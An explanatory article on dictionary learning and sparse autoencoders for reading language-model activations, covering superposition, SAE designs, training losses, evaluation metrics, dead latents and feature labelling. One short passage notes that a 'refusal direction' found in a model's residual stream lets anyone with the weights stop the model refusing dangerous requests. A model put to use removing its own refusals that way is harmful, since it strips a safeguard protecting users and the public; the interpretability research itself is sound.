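# Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders: how they make AI models readable, and how openly the research is shared

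## What a model's activations are, and why single neurons seemed unreadable

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing complicated data as combinations of a few simple parts. The methods learn these parts from many examples, and the list of parts is the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does this for the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It turns thousands of numbers with no evident meaning into a short list of active dictionary entries, many of which a person can name, such as "text in French" or "a bug in this code".

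SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network rather than just its outputs. Engineers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers (weights, or parameters) that determine how the model behaves. So a model's makers can't just look up how it reaches an answer. People who work on AI safety want to know this because a model can pass a test for reasons that stop holding outside the test. Companies, non-profit groups and universities have published much of their work on SAEs, including finished dictionaries that anyone can download. That openness matters because the same knowledge might also help someone build more powerful systems or misuse existing ones.

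### From text to activations

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. In a large model, each list contains several thousand numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers, and the model then computes a probability for every token that could come next.

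Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer treats the list at each token position as a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. Both components take the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, as input and add their results to it. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one point inside itself for one token, such as the residual stream after the twelfth layer at the word "bank". That activation usually differs between a sentence about rivers and one about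 loans, because by then attention has mixed in the context.

Neurons are part of the MLP. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to that list, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the longer list, after the nonlinear function is applied, is the output of one neuron. The classic nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a ReLU neuron is either inactive or active to some degree.

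### Concepts as directions

A list of three numbers defines a point in ordinary space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of four thousand numbers does the same in a space of four thousand dimensions. *The Story So Far* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a model of three neurons. A researcher collects the model's activations on many texts about cats, averages them, and gets something like 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The arrow to that point is a candidate for the "cat" direction. If a new activation points in nearly the same direction, the model is probably processing something about cats.

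The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that a model represents a feature (a property of the input) as a direction, and that an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Researchers measure a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. They change the strength by adding or subtracting some amount of the direction while the model runs. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Older evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words, where "king" minus "man"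 plus "woman" lands close to "queen".

Barez and colleagues list several studies of exceptions, where features interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A lot of evidence supports the weaker claim that many concepts have a direction, but the stronger claim that every concept has one is doubtful.

Even if concepts are directions, we still have to choose which directions to examine. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument about word embeddings that also applies to the residual stream. If we apply a random invertible transformation to all the vectors and undo it in the weights that read from them, the model behaves exactly as before, although every individual coordinate has changed. So we have no more reason to look for meaning in the seventeenth number of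 the residual stream than in any other direction. The argument doesn't apply to the MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinear function there acts on each number separately. The paper calls this a privileged basis. Training somewhat favors lining features up with neurons in such a basis, so neurons are the natural first thing to try to read.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers first tried to read single neurons mostly in image models. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Many were quite readable. Some fired for curves at one angle, and others for dog heads seen from any side. But neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

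One might suspect that these images share some property that people overlook. Olah and colleagues considered this and rejected it, on the evidence of feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen neuron fires strongly. For 4e:55 the technique produced cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible common theme. They called such neurons polysemantic. (In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, reread 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *I Can See Everything* (2026).)

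Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues also found a hint about where the mixing comes from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so the network mixes cars and dogs after it has already separated them. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

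Neurons seemed harder to read in language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare in large ones. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists similar earlier findings, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which each neuron in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

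### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues turned the hint into a general hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of them.

Suppose three features share the plane, with their arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, projecting onto its direction gives 1. Projecting onto either of the other two gives −0.5, although neither feature is present. This false reading is called interference. It is harmless here because a ReLU turns −0.5 into zero, which makes all three readings correct.

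When two features are on at once, the reading for each drops to 0.5, half of what it should be. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are on.

Whether the scheme works depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present on half of all tokens, independently of the others, then two or more occur together on half of all tokens, and the scheme is useless. If each is present on one token in a hundred, this happens on only about three tokens in ten thousand. Even among the tokens where at least one feature is present, 99 in 100 give a clean reading, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare errors.

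Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

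The pentagon is riskier. Neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is on produces a false reading of about +0.31 on each neighbour, which a ReLU doesn't remove because it is positive. The network can subtract a threshold first, but that shrinks the true reading too, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the subject, notes. Collisions can also make the wrong concept appear. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), also on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If "apple" lies between the other two on a regular pentagon and only "dog" and "heart" are present, they read 0.19 each and "apple" reads 0.62.

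The number of directions that can all be at exact right angles to each other equals the number of dimensions, but the number that can be at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A real model with thousands of dimensions could therefore hold a huge number of features with only slight interference between any two. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features suit superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need their own directions with less interference.

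Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues got a toy network to compute absolute values in superposition. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network needs wider layers to be able to compute every task than to store the answers.

If the hypothesis is right, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are more features than neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. For example, a network could represent three features at right angles in three dimensions, with none aligned with a single neuron, and every neuron would respond to a mixture of features. Barez and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons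 for every feature. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can find readable features whether or not superposition is present, so the success of SAEs does not prove the hypothesis that motivated them.

By late 2026 the dispute had extended to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do. Cammarata now attributes the classic examples to other causes, and Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

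### Where dictionary learning comes from

Dictionary learning is older than the problem of unreadable neurons in AI models. Neuroscientists had proposed that the brain represents what it perceives by activating a few elements out of many. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested the idea on photographs of natural scenes. They searched for a dictionary of small image patterns, such that adding a handful of them together would rebuild any patch of a photograph. They had not built edges into the procedure, but the patterns it found were mostly short edges at various positions and angles, much like those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex.

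Sparse coding looks for a dictionary D and, for each data point h, a list of coefficients z such that h ≈ Dz and almost all of z is zero. The dictionary usually has more entries than h has numbers. In superposition, a model's features combine to form an activation. Sparse coding tries to recover those features from the activation, just as it recovers edges from an image patch. Results from a related field, compressed sensing, give some reason to expect this to work, because a long list of numbers can often be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries if most entries are zero. Dictionary learning is harder because it must find the directions in D as well as the strengths in z.

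Older methods also ran a separate search for each data point's coefficients, which Barez and colleagues note does not scale to modern language models. An SAE instead learns to predict the coefficients in a single step. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, traces the approach to a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey and two 2023 papers, one by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and one by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic.

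### What researchers can make public

A group that trains an SAE could publish its findings, including how the method works and what the group found. It could also release the code that trains and inspects the SAE, the trained dictionary (the SAE's own weights, often with labels for its entries), and the weights of the language model under study. A model whose weights anyone can download has "open weights".

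With the findings and code, a competent outside team can repeat the work on another model if it can pay for the computing. A trained dictionary saves that cost, but it fits only the model, and the place inside it, whose activations it was trained on. A dictionary for a closed model is therefore of little use to people who cannot record that model's activations. Open weights let anyone record activations, train new dictionaries and alter the model.

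Knowledge or a tool is dual use if it can be used both to protect and to harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The refusal direction is an example of both. A developer can use it to study why a model refuses dangerous requests, and anyone with the model's weights can use it to stop the model from refusing them.

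## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features

To train an SAE, researchers first choose one place inside a language model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run the model over a large body of text and record the activation there for every token. They need a lot of text because the dictionary can only include features that occur in that text. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained each SAE in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) on a billion tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 40 billion for an SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

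Covering a whole model this way takes many SAEs. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after every layer of seven models. The team discarded activations of extreme length, which were most common at the first token of a text, to keep the training stable. (Two relatives of the SAE cover more than one place. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and a crosscoder fits one dictionary to several layers at once.)

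### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of latent values, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an activation. The encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

- x is the activation, a list of n numbers.
- W_enc is a matrix of weights with M rows and n columns, where M is much larger than n. Each row belongs to one latent. Multiplying the matrix by x projects the activation onto each row, which gives M numbers.
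- b_enc is a list of M numbers called biases. The encoder adds one to each projection, and the result is the latent's pre-activation.
- σ is a function that sets most pre-activations to zero. In the basic design it is the ReLU.
- f(x) is the resulting list of M latent values. The few that aren't zero belong to the active latents.

The decoder then computes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_dec has n rows and M columns. Column i, written dᵢ, is the direction that belongs to latent i, and these M columns are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's value and adds up the results. It also adds b_dec, a list of n numbers that is the same for every token and acts as a starting point. The total, x̂ ("x-hat"), is the reconstruction. Written out, it has the form that the linear representation hypothesis describes:

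x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

In *Qwen-Scope*, each SAE for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B takes in 4,096 numbers and has about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. Its two matrices contain over half a billion weights. A set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model.

### Three directions in a plane

Take the three directions 120 degrees apart that served earlier to illustrate superposition:

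d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose these are the columns of W_dec, W_enc is its transpose (so each latent reads and writes along the same direction), and all biases are zero.

If the activation is (2, 0), which is twice d₁, the three projections are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into the codes (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), which is exactly the original activation.

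If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2), and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The codes are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (1/4, √3/4). This reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length, because each feature lowers the other's projection from 1 to 0.5.

The error comes from the encoder, since the dictionary would have rebuilt the activation perfectly from the codes (1, 1, 0). A bias of 0.5 on every latent would fix this case, but the activation (2, 0) would then get the codes (2.5, 0, 0). No choice of W_enc and b_enc gets every pair right at every strength. To read d₁ correctly however strongly d₂ or d₃ is present, the first row of W_enc would have to give zero when multiplied by either of them. In a plane, only a row of zeros does that, and it would also give zero for d₁. Older sparse coding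 methods, which search for the best codes for each activation separately, could find (1, 1, 0), but they are slower than an SAE.

### Squared error and a price for activity

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in whatever direction lowers a score called the loss. The basic loss for one activation is

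L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squares of the n differences between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, ‖f(x)‖₁ is the L1 norm, which here equals the sum of the latent values because none of them is negative. The number λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes this sum. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ leaves fewer latents active but loses information, while a low λ gives accurate reconstructions that are harder to read.

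Without the sparsity penalty, the SAE could copy every activation exactly by using two latents for each of the n coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative values. The latents would then be as hard to interpret as the original coordinates.

The L1 norm serves as a stand-in for the number of active latents, which would be a more natural thing to penalise. If a latent's value drops from 0.50 to 0.49, the L1 norm falls but the count stays the same, so the count provides no direction for gradient descent.

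The SAE can lower this penalty without activating fewer latents. If it halves all its latent values and doubles the length of every dᵢ, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty drops by half. Researchers prevent this by holding every column of W_dec at length 1, or by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its column in the penalty.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks values

Even without the loophole, the L1 penalty distorts the values. Suppose a single latent has to rebuild an activation of length a that lies along its own direction, and let z be the latent's value. The loss is

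(a − z)² + λz

The loss, (a − z)² + λz, has slope −2(a − z) + λ with respect to z, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the best value is 1.8, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. The correct value, 2, has no error but a higher loss of 0.8, so training settles on a value that is too low.

Researchers call this shrinkage. It reduces strong and weak features by the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share of their strength. With the same λ, a feature with a true strength of 0.3 comes out as 0.1, and anything below 0.2 comes out as zero.

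Gao and colleagues tested how much it helps to scale the values back up after training. They kept the dictionary and the choice of active latents, and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's, as shrinkage predicts, but using them closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise found that L1 training makes the learned directions worse, which rescaling can't repair.

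### Separating "whether" from "how much"

Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced shrinkage to the fact that the encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how strong each of them is. The penalty is only needed for the decision. Their Gated SAE therefore computes the two separately (leaving out a step that centres the activation):

f(x) = [W_gate x + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

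The bracket is 1 for each latent whose gate is positive and 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty applies to the positive gate values, which can shrink without harm because only their sign matters. The other factor sets how strongly each latent activates, and the penalty does not apply to it. Each row of W_mag is a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate, which reduces the number of weights.

A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the loss has an extra term that penalizes poor reconstruction when the positive gate values are sent through a frozen copy of the decoder. A training step then takes about 50% more compute. To keep the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for similar fidelity on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

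With shared rows, a Gated SAE turns out to be equivalent to an ordinary SAE with a different σ, which its inventors then adopted directly. It is called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own learned threshold θ. This helps in the pentagon of five features, where false readings are about 0.31. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings but also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 1.

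In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents, which doesn't push the active latents' values towards zero. But the thresholds are hard to learn. Suppose a latent's threshold is 0.50 and its pre-activation on some token is 0.70. Raising the threshold has no effect on the loss for that token until the threshold reaches 0.70, where the loss jumps. Because the slope is zero almost everywhere, gradient descent would never move the threshold.

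The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, though, because some tokens always have pre-activations close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

slope = (average rise in squared error when the latent drops out − λ) × density of tokens at the threshold

If a barely active latent reduces the error by less than its penalty λ, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold. If it reduces the error by more, training lowers the threshold. The training program estimates the slope from the tokens in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around θ. Too narrow a window catches few tokens and makes the estimate noisy, while too wide a window biases it by including tokens too far from θ. The program still computes the reconstruction with the true jump and uses the approximate slope only to update the weights, a method called a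 straight-through estimator.

### Keeping only the largest values

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from a 2013 method, computes all M pre-activations, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty or threshold. The loss is only the squared error, so there is no shrinkage. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly. With the other designs, they have to train several SAEs with different values of λ to find one that comes close to the number they want.

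The drawback of a fixed k is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much or little there is to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 4,096 tokens in a batch and k = 32, it keeps the 131,072 largest values across the batch. The average is still 32 per token, but in their experiments some tokens got a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens a text, whose activation carries little information.

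This makes a token's codes depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward in use. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection across the batch with one fixed threshold for all latents. They set it by taking the smallest value kept in each of a number of batches and averaging them.

It's hard to say which design is best. Gao and colleagues found TopK the best overall of the designs they compared. The JumpReLU team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and better than Gated SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at k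 = 16. The inventors of a method ran each of these comparisons, and their own method came out level or ahead. Barez and colleagues add that SAEs trained from different random starting points can differ more from each other than the designs do, and that few comparisons have taken this into account. TopK and JumpReLU both remain in use. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs use TopK, while another Alibaba group chose JumpReLU for its Qwen3 SAEs in 2026.

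### Matryoshka SAEs

All of these designs favour describing a token with as few latents as possible, and in a large dictionary this can lead specific latents to replace general ones. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for female names. The name "Lily" could activate both that latent and one specific to "Lily". But if the "Lily" latent's direction also includes the "female name" part, that latent alone is enough, and the general one stops firing on "Lily". Researchers call this absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, a general latent breaks up entirely into specific ones.

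Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, were meant to repair this. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, up to the full dictionary. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation from the first m₁ latents alone, then from the first m₂, and so on. The loss adds up all the squared errors:

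L(x) = Σ over sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + auxiliary term

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and the auxiliary term keeps latents from falling out of use. The early latents appear in every reconstruction, so they have to be broadly useful. If the smallest dictionary has no separate latent for "Lily", its "female name" latent must fire on "Lily" or that dictionary's reconstruction error goes up. A later, specialised latent can't reduce this error, because the small dictionary doesn't include it.

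Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data where they knew the true features. They arranged the features in a tree, so that a child feature occurred only with its parent, and gave each feature its own direction in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent did not activate when a child was present. In the Matryoshka SAE it still activated, and the learned directions closely matched the true ones.

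On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, in which Matryoshka SAEs were also the best or nearly the best at removing a chosen concept from the model. According to the same paper, the problems don't go away completely.

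### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE by three numbers.

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. For a TopK SAE it is simply k.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the SAE's error with that of a crude baseline which always guesses the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean‖²)

A perfect SAE has an FVE of 1, and one no better than the baseline has an FVE of 0. Because the errors are squared, FVE makes a reconstruction look better than it is. If the average activation were zero, the half-length reconstruction from the worked example would have an FVE of 0.75, even though both of its codes were half their correct values.

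To measure how much the SAE's errors worsen the language model's predictions, researchers run the model on some text, replace the activation x with x̂ at the SAE's location, let the remaining layers run, and record how much the model's loss rises. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

This rise in loss is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into "loss recovered", a scale on which an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Gao and colleagues object that setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but that figure understates how much was missing. With that SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing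 power.

FVE can also stay nearly constant while the rise in loss changes. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, each with an L0 of about 80 and about 160. Averaged over all layers, FVE hardly changed when L0 doubled, but the rise in loss generally shrank. So the additional active latents accounted for little of the activation's variance but still carried information that the model used. The experiment tested only two levels of L0, so it shows the direction of the effect but little about how its size varies with L0.

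SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs on attention outputs. In the residual stream and the MLPs, the reconstructions worked well in the first two layers, got markedly worse over the next few, and gradually improved after that. He et al. suggest that the model mixes its features more heavily in the layers where the reconstructions got worse, but they didn't test this.

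A larger dictionary wasn't always better. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those with 16,000 at the same L0. He and colleagues think feature splitting and absorption might be the reason. On Qwen3-4B, SAEs for the middle MLP layers had notably low FVE, although MLP SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than attention SAEs did.

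None of these numbers measures whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it would have a direction for each possible activation. It would get the best possible scores but have no structure to study. Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, but Barez and colleagues report, citing SAEBench, that improvements in sparsity and fidelity don't reliably make an SAE more useful in practice.

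### Dead latents

Many latents in a badly trained SAE never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in the last 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an SAE Anthropic trained earlier in 2024 were alive.

A dead latent tends to stay dead. If its pre-activation is negative on every token, the ReLU always outputs zero, so small changes to the latent's weights don't affect the loss and training doesn't adjust them. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die if its pre-activation is never among the k largest.

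Latents often die because of the activations rather than the training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one SAE recipe that left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The paper attributes the difference to outliers, which are individual dimensions with values far from the rest. Outliers can push the average activation far from zero. A latent whose random starting direction points away from that average is then negative on nearly every input before training begins. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, a measure of these outliers predicted how many latents would be dead at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU.

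Gao and colleagues found two remedies that did most of the work. One is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as in the worked example, and let the two drift apart during training. The other is an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed. It works as follows:

1. Compute the error that the active latents leave, e = x − x̂.
2. Take the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and let the decoder build an estimate ê of that error from them.
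3. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

This adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead. An older remedy, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new weights based on activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

The auxiliary loss is now standard and usually works. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that between 61% and 83% of latents were dead without it in SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B, and almost none were dead with it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to the vectors that a medical search system uses to represent texts. There, the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216, though the result varied a lot between the three training runs.

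It helps less with very sparse SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs still had many dead latents when L0 was as low as 15. Most of these fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. The paper takes this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. Having fewer dead latents also doesn't necessarily make a dictionary better, since a revived latent may still describe nothing of interest.

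### Scaling up in 2024

Gao and colleagues worked on dead latents because they wanted much larger dictionaries. A model as broad as GPT-4 presumably represents a huge number of features, and nobody knew whether SAEs would keep improving with size. The team trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 Small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's design, including GPT-4 itself.

With k fixed, the error fell as a power law in the number of latents, so each doubling of the dictionary cut it by roughly the same proportion. The fit was much better if the error was allowed to level off above zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which is much harder for a dictionary to capture. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

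Training compute rose quickly with dictionary size. The number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for GPT-4. A dictionary ten times as large therefore needs about four times as many tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much compute, so the total goes up around fortyfold.

The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was still improving when the team ran out of computing power. Some of the loss it caused in GPT-4 was therefore due to limited computing power rather than the method. But when Gao and colleagues looked at random examples of text that activated a latent, in a large share of cases the examples didn't yet share a single clear meaning, especially for GPT-4.

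## How features are named and tested

Training an SAE produces latents identified only by number. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and propose a description. They then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new text, and change the latent's value to see how the model's output changes.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did all of this at Anthropic with a very small language model. It had a single layer with 512 neurons in its MLP. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the outputs of those neurons and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. (Like many papers, theirs calls the latents themselves "features".)

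### Latent 3450

One of these latents, number 3450, is active on text in the Arabic script. The team could check this description without human judgement, because a program can recognise Arabic letters by their character codes. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Bricken and colleagues call this specificity, meaning that the concept is usually present when the latent is active.

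A latent is sensitive if it is usually on when the concept is present. Latent 3450 did less well on this measure. It did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", but another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the program's output was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The latent could still have been a pattern in the text that the model didn't use. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested its effect on the output by ablation. They ran the model up to the MLP, subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation, and let the model finish. In the example they show, every Arabic token became less likely, while a full stop, which other scripts also use, became more likely. Conversely, when they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the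 model produced text that matched the description. The SAE's training had used only the activations, not what the model does with them afterwards, so these effects are separate evidence for the description.

Looking at single neurons would not have revealed latent 3450, because the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. But when the team trained a second model from a different random start and fitted an SAE to it, they found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with latent 3450's.

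### Why the strongest examples flatter a latent

Bricken and colleagues chose latent 3450 because it was easy to test. For most latents, no program can recognise the concept, and researchers usually start with a list of the texts that activate the latent most. Such a list makes a latent look more specific than it is. When latent 3450 was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but only 25% were when it was barely active. That 25% is still about 190 times the share in ordinary text, so the weak activity isn't random. Someone who read only the top examples would miss most of the tokens that aren't in Arabic script.

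Many polysemantic neurons also seem to have one meaning when judged only by the examples that activate them most strongly. One argument for focusing on these examples is that strong activations matter most because they change the output most. This holds almost exactly in a one-layer model, because a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. It is a reasonable guess for deeper models.

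For their main comparison, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each interval up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the output tokens that the unit made more likely. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from a single rater who had worked on the project, but the gap is very large.

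### Descriptions written by language models

Millions of latents are too many to rate by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another, and SAE researchers adopted the method. In Bricken and colleagues' version, Claude saw 49 short excerpts marked with the latent's activity, including strong, weak and random examples and some with the same words in other contexts. Claude wrote a description of the latent, then used only that description in a new session to predict the latent's activity on each token of 60 new excerpts. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

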